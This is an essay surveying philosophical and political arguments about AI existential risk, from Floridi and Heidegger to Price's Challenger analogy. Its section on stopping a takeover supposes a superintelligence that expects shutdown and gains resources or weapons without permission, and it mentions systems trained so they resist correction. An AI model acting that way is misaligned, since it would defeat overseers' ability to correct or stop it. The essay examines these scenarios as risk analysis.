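Luciano Floridi put the argument from responsibility bluntly. Elon Musk had called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and Floridi (2016), in *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, replied that "humans, and not smart machines, are the problem". He wanted people to concentrate on avoiding serious mistakes in the design and use of technology. In *Should we be afraid of AI?* he gave the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter and had to remove after 16 hours because it was praising Hitler. Tay's behaviour came from the abuse users sent it, not from any ambitions of its own, and Microsoft had released it without making sure that users couldn't teach it to be vile.

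Floridi based part of his case on what computers could not do at the time. In a 2015 competition, a judge told a program that a car could not fit in a parking space because it was too small, and asked what was too small. The program answered that it was not a walking encyclopaedia. Floridi concluded that existing technology was no more a step towards real AI than climbing a tree is a step towards the moon. Language models now answer such questions easily, which weakens this part of his case.

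Floridi later described AI as successful "agency without intelligence". This description has held up better because it may also be true of language models. But it is not very reassuring, since a machine can do damage without understanding anything.

In the 2016 article, Floridi saw a serious risk that people would misuse smart technologies "to the detriment of both the species and the planet". He and Musk both thought AI could do harm, but they disagreed about where the harm would come from.

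Even if people are responsible for a danger, researchers may still need to study the machine. If a bridge collapses, a court may blame the engineer, but investigators still have to find out what happened to the steel. Anyone who argues that superintelligence deserves little attention would have to show that correcting familiar human failings is enough to prevent a catastrophe.

### The argument from human frailty

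Swoboda and colleagues tried to set out such an argument. By human frailty they mean the ordinary limits of people and organisations, such as poor foresight, bias, recklessness and selfishness. A designer may be careless about training data, a user may trust a system too much, and a regulator may favour one group over another. They assembled the argument from public comments, including a complaint by the roboticist Noel Sharkey about "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". In slightly simplified form, it runs:

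1. AI poses an existential risk only if human frailty plays a part.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. Therefore people can reduce the risk in this way.
4. There are already good reasons, unrelated to existential risk, to spend resources on reducing those frailties.
5. If steps 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend significant resources on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.
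6. Therefore there is little need to spend significant resources on those scenarios.

Swoboda and colleagues question step 1 by imagining researchers who work separately and behave sensibly, but whose results become dangerous in combination. A defender of the argument can answer that failing to coordinate and combining results without considering the risks are both collective frailties. Swoboda and colleagues think this answer has some merit, but it could make the argument trivial. Nearly every harm from technology can be traced back to some human decision. If all those decisions count as frailty, step 1 is as true of cars as it is of AI, and the advice to reduce the relevant frailties gives no practical guidance.

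A defender has to name the frailties that matter in order to give useful advice. Suppose one of them is that engineers train a system carelessly, so that it later resists correction. Nobody can warn them against this without knowing which ways of training make a system resist correction, and finding that out is research on loss of control. Step 5 then fails, because reducing the frailty requires some of the work it was supposed to make unnecessary.

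There is also a gap between steps 1 and 2, because something can be necessary for a disaster and still be very hard to change. A house fire needs oxygen, but nobody prevents fires by removing the air from houses. People have long tried to get rid of greed and overconfidence, without success. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, both pioneers of modern AI, disagree so widely about the danger that at least one set of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. That is a bad sign for any plan that relies on people becoming wiser in time, especially if humanity would get only one chance.

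The ordinary reasons in step 4 may also justify too little effort. A toy factory and an explosives factory both have reason to employ careful staff, but the explosives factory should spend far more on doing so. Its managers can't work out how much more without considering what an explosion would do.

The argument does support a weaker conclusion, which Swoboda and colleagues accept. Many serious risks from AI would shrink if people dealt with familiar human limitations, and recognising this would encourage effective regulation.

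### Chances to stop a takeover

A related argument is that a machine could take over only if people repeatedly failed to stop it. The roboticist Alan Winfield expressed this in 2014 as a chain of "ifs", which the science writer Shermer (2017) took up. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues developed it further in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023). AI systems depend on people for energy, chips and data centres. They argue that a superintelligence would presumably know this and try to preserve us, since it would need us as we need the plants that make oxygen. It could do without us only if mines, ships, power stations and chip factories all ran by themselves, and each major step towards such an economy would give people a chance to reconsider.

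Richards and colleagues apply the same reasoning to weapons. An AI with control of weapons of mass destruction could kill enormous numbers of people, but governments would first have to build weapons that it could operate alone. They think everyone should try to stop governments from building such weapons, whether or not superintelligence is possible.

An AI system's dependence on people would protect us less than this suggests. A farmer depends on cows and keeps them alive, but still controls their lives. Similarly, a system that needed human workers would have reason to keep some people alive and working, but everyone could still permanently lose their freedom.

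We also can't judge the risk from the number of steps alone, because it depends on how likely people are to act at each one. If a takeover requires five failures, and each has a 50 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 3 per cent. If each has a 90 per cent chance, the total is about 59 per cent.

Swoboda and colleagues think the answer depends on whether a superintelligence already exists. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, asked whether humans wouldn't notice a machine exterminating them and turn it off. But a superintelligence would expect people to try to turn it off, and might obtain resources or access to weapons without anyone's permission. Once a system is much more capable than its overseers, they can no longer outwit it. This reply is strongest when applied to a full superintelligence. People might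 still be able to stop a system that was only somewhat better than they are, or better at only some things. Schmidt himself said in 2023 that AI posed an existential risk, though he was mainly worried about malicious use.

The psychologist Steven Pinker prefers to act earlier. His advice about a doomsday computer, which Swoboda and colleagues quote, is "don't build one". They consider this the most promising point to intervene, but people would have to recognise a dangerous system before finishing it and then agree to stop. Models have developed abilities their developers did not predict, and developers still understand little of how the models work inside. Competition also gives companies a reason to play down the danger. When the 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause, no leading laboratory joined.

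Governments could impose a pause, but their power to do so may decline. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), AI companies will probably gain political and economic power, and their leaders tend to be people who believe in the benefits of advanced AI. Countries are also unlikely to accept lasting limits unless they can verify that their rivals accept them too. Coeckelbergh's worry about corporations is therefore relevant to the fear of machines, since a powerful company may be the main obstacle to stopping a dangerous system.

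### What companies gain from the warnings

James O'Sullivan, who studies technology and culture at University College Cork, thinks companies use the fear of an AI catastrophe to gain power. His essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in the magazine Noema in December 2025, calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power". He argues that executives who warn of catastrophe present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that requires enormous investment, little regulation and decisions made by a few people. He thinks companies' safety teams help them too, because ordinary regulation looks trivial beside papers about preventing human extinction.

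*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists several ways companies benefit from talk of existential risk. It is good publicity, because a product that could end the world must be powerful. It also helps companies recruit by making the work sound important, attracts investors, and gives companies influence over the rules. Media companies benefit too, because dramatic stories attract readers.

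The claim about prestige is plausible. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complained that journalists hardly questioned the source of such claims because they assumed the technology's makers knew best. He thinks Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations the rest of us can't understand. He is right that building a model does not make someone an expert on how governments or economies will respond to it.

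But Coxon is an odd example of the industry's salesmanship, because he accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". O'Sullivan himself also recounts that the end-of-the-world story is older than the companies that now profit from it, so at most they have adopted it and found it useful.

Critics disagree about how companies use the story to influence regulation. O'Sullivan thinks companies want as little regulation as possible. The list by Bristow and colleagues includes burdensome rules that only large companies can afford to follow, and the chance to avoid rules on less dramatic products. The free-market think tank R Street also fears excessive regulation, and explains such regulation with the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists". The name comes from American bans on selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers supported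 because the bans increased their illegal sales. In R Street's account, advocates of AI safety are the Baptists.

Each account may be right about some companies and some laws. But if a critic counts both strict and lax rules as evidence that companies got what they wanted, no outcome could show that the critic was wrong. One of O'Sullivan's own examples, President Biden's 2023 order, fits his account badly, because companies that wanted minimal regulation would not have welcomed it. He observes that the order placed its strongest obligations on the developers of the most capable models, who had to share technical information with the government and show that their models stayed within safety limits.

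A different story about AI may suit companies better. Mudd's September 2026 Prospect essay, *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, borrows an idea from the philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote after Hiroshima that people could produce far more than they could imagine. People can picture the mushroom clouds of nuclear war and the morgues of a pandemic, but loss of control over a superintelligence is described in probabilities and technical language. Mudd thinks this lets people talk about the end of humanity while barely imagining anything. That is hard to reconcile with Coeckelbergh's view that old religious stories make the AI apocalypse compelling.

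Mudd writes that the people accelerating AI imagine utopia in much more detail. They describe a world without disease or work, in which humans leave the Earth and perhaps their biological bodies. Sam Altman has spoken of uploading his brain, and the investor Marc Andreessen has written of becoming "technological supermen". Andreessen argues in his manifesto that hesitation causes suffering and death that faster progress would have prevented. This story is convenient for a company that wants to move quickly, because it makes caution look cruel. Warnings of extinction are less convenient, because they give governments a reason to intervene.

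### Signatories and lobbyists

Many people who warn about extinction do not stand to make money from AI. Swoboda and colleagues note that academics, politicians, philanthropists and members of civil society signed the 2023 statement alongside the executives. Hinton left Google that year so he could criticise the industry freely. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) reports that the signatories included the three most cited living AI scientists, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever worked at OpenAI at the time, so he did have a financial stake.

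People outside companies can have other interests, such as grants and reputations. O'Sullivan argues that donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through careful calculation, have funded much of the research on AI safety and influenced what researchers study. Bristow and colleagues add that well-meaning academics may serve companies' interests without intending to. Both points are fair, but they apply to both sides of the debate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the article by Richards and colleagues, is a vice president at Google. He and his co-authors say that sensible approaches to existential risk need not involve regulation like that for nuclear technology. That conclusion is convenient for Google, but readers still have to address the argument for it.

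Companies often oppose regulation by playing down risks. Swoboda and colleagues mention the tobacco and energy industries as examples. They also mention Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, who dismissed many predictions about AI as speculative and wanted attention on its current problems. Other companies have appealed to national competitiveness. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), OpenAI told the US government that state AI laws could make the country less competitive and undermine its security. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models.

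In July 2024 whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about safety risks. Swoboda and colleagues take this as evidence that the company wanted less discussion of harm. The company might also have liked vague warnings about future machines and disliked specific complaints about its own conduct, as critics who say that companies gain from existential-risk framing would expect.

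Research on regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve itself, confirms that company influence is a serious concern. Researchers interviewed 17 policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts mainly feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that emphasised some goals too much. Fifteen said that companies exert influence by setting the agenda, and seven mentioned the industry's status. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* found 249 cases fitting patterns of corporate capture in 100 articles published around the time of the European Union's negotiations on its AI law and three international summits. Warnings of extinction could be one way to set an agenda, but these totals do not show how often companies used them this way.

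*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which plans to sell shares to the public, told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The filing's section on risks has about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Shareholders can sue a company that hides important risks, so cautious lawyers might have included the warning whatever the executives believed. It may therefore be neither a boast about the product, as a cynic could read it, nor a sign of sincerity, as a sympathetic reader could.

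### Convenient and true

Critics who show that a company benefits from warning about AI have given us a reason to trust the company's word less, but they have not shown that the danger is unreal. If a woman who sells umbrellas tells every customer that it is going to rain, her forecast is worthless, but it may still rain, and anyone can look at the sky to judge for themselves.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose we put the chance that a danger is real at 10 per cent, and a company would warn us about it 80 per cent of the time whether it was real or not. Its warning should leave our estimate at 10 per cent, because we would have been just as likely to hear it if there were no danger. Now suppose a researcher with nothing to gain would give the warning 40 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 10 per cent of the time if it were not. That warning should raise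 our estimate to about 31 per cent. A warning from a second researcher who had learned to worry from the first would add much less. Like the fear's religious origins, the source of a warning does not count against an argument that we can check for ourselves.

Bristow and colleagues report that some AI ethicists want safety researchers to acknowledge that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies "regardless of the validity of that concern". A safety researcher can acknowledge this and still make the full case that the risk is real. O’Sullivan grants that abstract work on superintelligence clarified questions about control and long-term risk, and ends by asking who gets to decide what kinds of intelligence we build.

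That question becomes more pressing if the warnings are true, because it is hard to defend letting a company with a product to sell decide everyone's survival. OpenAI had an internal check of sorts in its non-profit board, which could dismiss the chief executive. In November 2023 the board tried to dismiss Altman over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them and Altman, and he returned while board members resigned. One episode can't prove O'Sullivan's conclusion that the company was never about saving humanity, but it does show how easily a safeguard inside a company can fail when its staff and its largest investor want something else. That should worry people who fear superintelligence as much as people who fear corporations.

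## Can a technology be an existential threat without killing anyone?

Some philosophers think AI could be an existential threat even if it never escapes human control, no company abuses it and nobody dies. They use "existential" for whatever concerns the nature of human life, as in "existential crisis". In this sense, a technology threatens us if it takes away our freedom, our judgement or our ability to find meaning. Coeckelbergh follows this tradition when he complains that end-of-the-world scenarios leave out the question of what lives we want to lead.

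A permanent loss of freedom is existential in both senses. But the philosophers also worry about partial or gradual losses, including some that most people would never notice.

### Heidegger's greater danger

On 30 October 1955 Martin Heidegger gave a speech in Messkirch, his home town in Germany, in honour of the composer Conradin Kreutzer. He mentioned that a third world war might annihilate humanity, then said that "a far greater danger" threatened once the danger of war had passed (as translated in Trauma and Philosophy's *Our Greatest Danger*, 2021). He feared that people would come to accept calculation as the only way of thinking. They would be brilliant at planning and inventing but would stop reflecting on what any of it meant.

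Heidegger had explained this danger in *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954). He wrote that we can regard an airliner on a runway as an object, but in modern life it is mainly a capacity for transport, ready when someone needs it. He called anything that people see this way "standing-reserve", roughly a stock waiting for use. Another of his examples is a forester who walks the same paths as his grandfather but now works to supply cellulose to the paper industry. The paper goes to newspapers, which supply the public with opinions. Heidegger thought people were starting to see one another as stock too, and he cited the phrase "human resources" as evidence.

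He called this way of seeing "Enframing" and thought it was dangerous because it drives out every other way of seeing, so that people forget a forest could be anything except timber. He therefore wrote that the threat "does not come in the first instance from the potentially lethal machines". But he denied that Enframing was a fate nobody could change.

This idea applies to AI, for example when a company treats private conversations as raw material for training a chatbot. Hecker (2018), in *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, argues that existential risk researchers do something similar when they turn the future of humanity into a "technological optimisation problem". A researcher might, for instance, rank possible futures by how many happy minds each would contain, without asking whether a number could express what makes a future good.

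Heidegger's comparison with war is harder to defend. He may have meant only that people who had escaped the bomb would wrongly believe they were safe, which is a reasonable warning. But if he meant that thoughtlessness would be worse than annihilation, he was wrong by his own standard, because annihilation would also end the reflection he hoped to save.

### Coeckelbergh's vulnerability transformations

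In *Human Being @ Risk*, published the year before his essay on AI, Coeckelbergh (2013) applied some of Heidegger's earlier philosophy to more ordinary dangers. He places risk in the relation between people and their world. A river, for example, is a danger to people who live beside it and have something to lose, and the size of the danger depends on their walls, warnings and insurance. Most accounts instead treat risk either as a fact about the world, such as the yearly chance of a flood, or as a matter of perception, such as how much people fear floods.

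People use technology to make themselves less vulnerable, but each defence creates new vulnerabilities. A flood wall keeps out ordinary floods, which encourages people to build houses behind it, so many more people suffer if it breaks. Coeckelbergh calls such changes vulnerability transformations. He thinks people change along with their defences, so he wants us to ask which transformations we want, whereas risk experts usually ask which risks are acceptable.

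Imagine a man of eighty with a weak heart who lives alone. His daughter phones every evening because he might collapse with nobody there. Then she buys an AI system that monitors his heartbeat, chats with him and calls an ambulance in an emergency. He is much less likely to die unnoticed, but he depends on a company that could raise its prices, leak his recordings or go bankrupt. His daughter worries less and starts to phone only on Sundays, so he is lonelier. He also gets used to checking his readings before he goes out, and after fifty years of daily walks, going for one without the device begins to seem reckless.

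An engineer could count the deaths that such systems prevent, and a psychologist could measure whether their owners feel safer. The family would want to know both, but would still have to decide whether they like the way they now live. They might keep the system and agree that the daughter will go on phoning every evening. The calls would make no difference to his heart, but they would address one of the new vulnerabilities.

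It is less clear how to judge a technology that changes the values people judge it by. The man might have called the device intrusive before he had it, but now he calls it sensible. In *Mark Coeckelbergh*, a review of the book, Lemmens (2014) explains that for Coeckelbergh values are tied to the technologies people live with, so nobody can evaluate a technology from outside. Coeckelbergh recommends using imagination and emotions, with the help of novels, to think about future vulnerabilities. This at least lets people consult their present values before a technology changes them. Lemmens also complains that the book ignores the danger Heidegger saw in technology and never explains what all human beings have in common, except perhaps vulnerability. Without that explanation, it is hard to say when a change has taken away something essential.

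Coeckelbergh is surely right that people will never be invulnerable, but some ways of transforming their vulnerabilities are much better than others. Smallpox vaccination exposed people to side effects and made them rely on manufacturers, but hardly anyone would want the disease back. Coeckelbergh compares humanity to Achilles, the Greek hero who died from a wound to the one weak spot he could never get rid of, his heel. People who accept that they will always have weak spots still have good reason to find out which ones could kill them.

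The theory is also useful to people who fear extinction. Suppose a government tried to prevent loss of control of AI by letting a single agency inspect every computer in the country. Everyone would be less vulnerable to a dangerous AI system but more vulnerable to the agency. Someone who looked only at the change in the chances of an AI catastrophe would miss the increased vulnerability to the agency.

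### "Superhuman" machines and human judgement

The way people talk about AI may also do harm. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Shannon Vallor (2024), a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to the word "superhuman", whether the speaker is promising triumph or predicting doom. Yoshua Bengio warns that people could lose control to superhuman AI. At a conference in September 2023, Vallor asked him how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could be superhuman merely because it solves problems faster.

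Vallor argues that doing something faster or more accurately than people is different from being more than human. If we call a fast problem-solver superhuman, we imply that solving problems is what matters most about us, and we forget about the rest. She thinks this way of talking makes people value human agency and autonomy less. For example, someone who thinks of a judge as a slow device for producing verdicts will see little reason to keep her once a faster one is available.

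Vallor shares Bengio's concern about putting unpredictable AI systems in charge of infrastructure and weapons, and says he could explain it without the word "superhuman". She is right, but her objection to the word doesn't make the danger he describes less serious, because he could say "better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking" instead.

Her claim that the word "superhuman" changes how people value themselves is causal, like the distraction hypothesis. Researchers could test it by giving two groups the same article, with "superhuman" in one version and "highly capable" in the other, and then asking the readers how willing they are to let software decide a custody case.

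Nir Eisikovits, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, is more worried about what using AI does to people. In his 2023 Scientific American essay *AI Is an Existential Threat*, he calls the risk existential "in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense". People constantly make judgments, such as whom to hire, who should get a loan and what to watch. They stay good at this through practice, so they will get worse at it as they leave more of these decisions to software. He also expects people to make fewer lucky discoveries, because recommendation systems choose for them in advance, and students to think less critically if chatbots end writing assignments. Humanity would survive all this, but people's lives would be poorer.

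Eisikovits dismissed the extinction scenarios as science fiction, partly because AI at the time could not make and carry out complicated plans. The hacking tests of 2026 show that it now can. But his argument about judgement gets stronger as AI improves, because people have more reason to rely on a system that is usually right.

Losing judgement matters more than losing a skill such as working out square roots by hand, because people need judgement to supervise the machines. A manager who has let software choose employees for ten years can read its reasons for preferring one candidate but may not notice when those reasons are bad. In that case, the losses that worry Eisikovits would also make AI harder to control, and writers on accumulative risk fear that many such losses could together cause a society to collapse. The decline is not inevitable, though. Chess players have improved by training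 with programs that can beat them, because they still play their own games.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI executives argued publicly about how much people should let AI decide. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people at Anthropic think humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Supporters of this view say that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less or not at all. By the same reasoning, they argue that if AI could prevent disasters and cure diseases better than anyone, refusing to let it would be irrational and perhaps unethical.

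Rivals rejected this. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on AI, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei called letting AI govern "a terrible idea" but had mixed views about letting it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accepted that AI's autonomy in building the next AI systems might need limits. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control.

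Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei compared government by AI to autocracy. A dictator might make decisions more efficiently than a parliament, but that would not justify giving up self-government. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) pointed out that he did not address his earlier remarks. In February he had told the New York Times that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases. But Mills also quotes him as saying that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

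The case for a handover assumes that AI works well and saves lives. The executives who objected therefore agreed with Vallor and Eisikovits that people could lose something important to a machine that harms nobody. Amodei went further and, taken literally, put self-government above safety. He wrote, in the post that Castro quotes, that people must not trade away legitimate government or self-rule to become safer or more efficient.

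His distinction between governing and completing tasks is hard to maintain. A city might let an AI system direct its ambulances, then plan its bus routes, then choose which schools to repair first. The system may do each of these tasks better than the officials did. But after a few years the city council might have little left to decide, although nobody voted to let AI govern. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears a future like this, in which nobody understands the systems that run finance, politics and science.

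Whether a decision should be left to a machine may depend on whether people agree about the goal. Nearly everyone wants ambulances to arrive quickly, so a city loses little by letting a machine choose the route. But people disagree about which schools deserve the money, and arguing about such things is a large part of governing themselves. Heidegger might object that the comparison with self-driving cars treats every decision as a service that the best supplier should provide. This objection is strong for school funding but weak for braking, because if human drivers kill more people than machines do, the drivers' freedom exposes pedestrians to a risk they never agreed to.

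### Philosophers who wanted more fear

Some philosophers of technology have seen a need for apocalyptic warnings. Günther Anders and Hans Jonas, who were fellow students at Marburg, where Heidegger taught, both thought people were not frightened enough.

In his 1956 essay on nuclear weapons, *Reflections on the H Bomb*, Anders divided history into three chapters. In the first, all men are mortal. In the second, which he associated with the Nazi extermination camps, all men can be exterminated. In the third, humanity as a whole can be exterminated. Anders thought people knew this but could not feel it. In his view, we have scruples about murdering one man, fewer about shooting a hundred, and none about bombing a city out of existence, because our emotions cannot grow with the number of victims. He concluded that "our fear is by far too small", which makes a catastrophe more likely because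 nothing holds back people who cannot feel what they are about to do.

Anders called this mismatch between doing and feeling the "Promethean gap", according to *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*. He wanted people to close it by exercising their moral imagination, though he admitted this might be impossible. The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024) quotes his advice to "have the courage to be frightened, and to frighten others, too".

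Anders also anticipated the dispute of November 2026. He complained in his essay that people were leaving moral responsibility to "electronic oracles", computers that calculate the best means to a goal. Those who use the machines forget to ask whether the goal is right, and the machines cannot treat the survival of the world as just another factor in the calculation. Eisikovits presents the loss of judgement as something to worry about instead of the apocalypse, but Anders thought it could lead to one.

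Jonas gave fear a place in ethics. His 1973 essay *Technology and Responsibility* discusses a chorus in Sophocles' *Antigone* that praises man for ploughing the earth and fishing the sea. The Greeks could assume that neither activity did lasting harm. Modern technology can do permanent damage, so Jonas thought people had acquired a duty to look much further ahead.

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas proposes that because nobody can confidently foresee a new technology's effects, the people in charge should give more weight to predictions of ruin than to predictions of paradise. He meant this for decisions that affect everyone, and how much evidence such a prediction needs is a separate question. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, a review of the book in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes his principle that nobody may gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity. A technology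 that killed everyone would violate this principle, and so would one that kept everyone alive but took away their freedom.

Jonas's rule gives less guidance when every option has a bad prognosis. Someone who wants to slow AI down can predict a loss of control, and someone who wants to speed it up can predict a pandemic that only advanced AI could have stopped. They would then have to go back to the evidence to compare the two predictions.

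Jonas also defended people whose warnings do not come true. "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", he wrote, so mocking the alarmists afterwards would be unjust. Any failed prophet could use this excuse, but we can often check whether the warning made a difference. Scientists warned that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, governments banned them, and the layer began to recover. If nobody had acted and the layer had recovered anyway, the scientists would have been wrong.

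The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy built on both men's work. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, he retells a parable by Anders about Noah, who is tired of warning people about a flood that never comes. One day Noah dresses in mourning and announces that many people have died. When his neighbours ask who, he tells them they are the dead, and that it happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to help him build the ark, "so that it may become false".

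Dupuy thinks people fail to act because they do not believe what they know. In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, a 2005 lecture, he recalls that before the First World War the philosopher Henri Bergson considered a war with Germany both probable and impossible. More research would not have helped Bergson, since he already had the information. Dupuy therefore rejects the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of scientific certainty should not delay protection against serious damage. He thinks the principle is wrong to treat uncertainty as the obstacle, because people fail to act even when they are certain.

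Dupuy's alternative is "enlightened doomsaying", in which people imagine that the catastrophe is a fixed part of the future and look back at the present from there. But if they then prevent the catastrophe, it was never part of the future. Dupuy tries to solve this problem by asking people to picture a future terrible and credible enough to make them block it, "barring an accident". He insists that the small probability that they fail, ε, must be greater than zero, because a catastrophe with no place in the future would not frighten anyone into preventing it.

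This is hard to accept as a theory of time, but the practical advice does not depend on the theory. A doctor can ask a smoker to imagine his own funeral without either of them thinking the date is fixed. The size of ε also matters. If the chance of an accident were 1 per cent every year, the chance of at least one in a century would be about 63 per cent. Fear may not have the effect Anders and Dupuy wanted, since some campaigners think the extinction message has failed partly because people avoid thinking about death.

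Dupuy also fears a future in which people survive but live badly. In the 2005 lecture, he wants to spare our descendants a situation in which "no human life worthy of the name is possible". In *Ce ne sera pas un bang, mais un long gémissement* (2022), he suggests that the thing to fear most may be a long downward spiral in which people adapt to misery and oppression. According to Lemmens, Coeckelbergh's advice in *Human Being @ Risk* to use imagination and emotion comes from Jonas and Anders. So philosophers of technology who disagree about apocalyptic warnings do not divide neatly into those who fear extinction and those who fear a diminished life.

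### Survival and flourishing

The obvious objection to worrying about a diminished life is that people must survive to flourish. The dead cannot reflect, make judgements or choose which vulnerabilities to live with. Anders thought extinction would even make the past meaningless, because every love and struggle would have been in vain if nobody remained to remember it. Extinction is also irreversible, while people who had lost the habit of judging could perhaps learn it again. If extinction and a diminished life were equally likely and we could prevent only one, we should prevent extinction.

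But we rarely face that choice, and we can't decide how much effort to spend on survival just by knowing that it is necessary. A composer has to eat to write music, but once she has enough food, she can get on with composing. How much more people should do to prevent extinction depends on how likely it is and on whether their efforts would help.

Survival is also not enough. Mills reports that Elon Musk has said people will be "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives. A pet Labrador is safe, well fed and often happy. But if a plan to prevent extinction left humanity in that position, most of us would think the plan had gone badly wrong. Anyone making such a plan therefore needs some idea of what is worth preserving besides life.

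We also can't be sure that a diminished society would recover. The man with the heart monitor no longer wants to go for a walk without it, and people who had always let machines decide for them might not want to start deciding for themselves. If nobody ever wanted to, the loss would be permanent, and it could be an existential catastrophe in both senses of "existential". Few of us would choose such a life for our grandchildren, even if they would be content with it. This counts against the objection that nothing bad would have happened to these people if they were content.

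## Why do defenders say extreme outcomes belong in risk analysis?

People whose job is to prevent disasters spend much of their time on events that will probably never happen. Pilots practise landing with a dead engine, and hospitals test generators they may not need for years. Defenders of research on existential risk say studying how AI could end or cripple humanity is the same kind of precaution. Anyone who disagrees has to explain why AI is an exception, or why the danger is too unlikely to justify a precaution.

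### Big bang, low bar

Huw Price, who co-founded Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, makes this argument in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. He offers the title as a slogan. He hopes it will do for risk what "correlation is not causation" does for statistics, reminding people of a principle that they accept but easily forget. His reasoning has four steps:

1. The worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it.
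2. Dismissing a real danger of extinction (a false negative) would cost vastly more than investigating one that turned out to be imaginary (a false alarm).
3. So people who want to set the danger aside must meet a much higher standard of proof than people who want to take it seriously.
4. Those who dismiss the danger from AI have not met that standard.

Price directs step 4 mainly at the editors of Nature, who had dismissed the warnings as fearmongering. He argues that the editors could not have known the warnings were wrong, at least not with the confidence such high stakes require, though he does not claim to know that they are right.

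His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold had caused the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets, to fail. Six months earlier, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which supplied the rockets, had warned managers of a possible catastrophe. The day before the launch, with below-freezing temperatures forecast, he and his colleagues argued for hours that it was too dangerous to fly. Thiokol's managers agreed at first, but NASA officials objected, and one asked sarcastically whether he should wait until April to launch. The managers then overruled their engineers.

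Price also cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who took part in the official inquiry. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers Feynman asked put the risk at about 1 in 100. With a launch every day, the managers' figure would mean one disaster in about 274 years, and the engineers' figure more than three a year. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions and two ended in disaster, a rate much closer to the engineers' estimate than to the managers' figure.

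Price wants a much stricter standard for AI. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day, so three serious accidents a year would be a rate of roughly 1 in 10 million flights. He treats this as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from a technology that could wipe out our species.

People remember the Challenger warning partly because it came true. Hardly anyone remembers engineers who demanded a delay over a part that would have worked, so we can't judge from this case how often such warnings are right. Price admits that Boisjoly and his colleagues had designed the system they were worried about, whereas nobody has yet built a superintelligence. Waiting for warmer weather would also have done NASA fairly little harm, while waiting for proof that advanced AI is safe could lead to many deaths if AI would have found new treatments in the meantime.

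The comparison with flying has a similar weakness. Passengers accept a small risk because they want to get somewhere, and people might reasonably accept a larger one from a technology that could end most disease. How much risk to accept is also a different question from how much risk deserves investigation. Price is most convincing when he asks only for investigation, because it usually takes few resources and even a very small risk can justify it.

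### Who answers for a mistake?

Price takes his account of responsibility from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who argued in 2007 that scientists are responsible for considering the consequences of error. A scientist who says the evidence for a danger is too weak might be wrong, and other people would suffer for the mistake. We expect everyone else to consider what will happen if they are wrong, which is why reckless driving is a crime, and Douglas saw no reason to exempt scientists. She rejected the view that scientists should report what the evidence supports and leave the consequences to politicians.

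She compared an emergency room with a criminal court. Doctors would rather examine many people with indigestion than send one home with a heart attack, while courts would rather free some guilty people than imprison an innocent one. The standard of proof depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, as some invented numbers show. If missing a heart attack is 99 times as bad as keeping a healthy patient overnight, doctors should keep anyone whose chance of having one is above 1 per cent. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as freeing a guilty one, a jury should convict only when it is more than 90 per cent sure.

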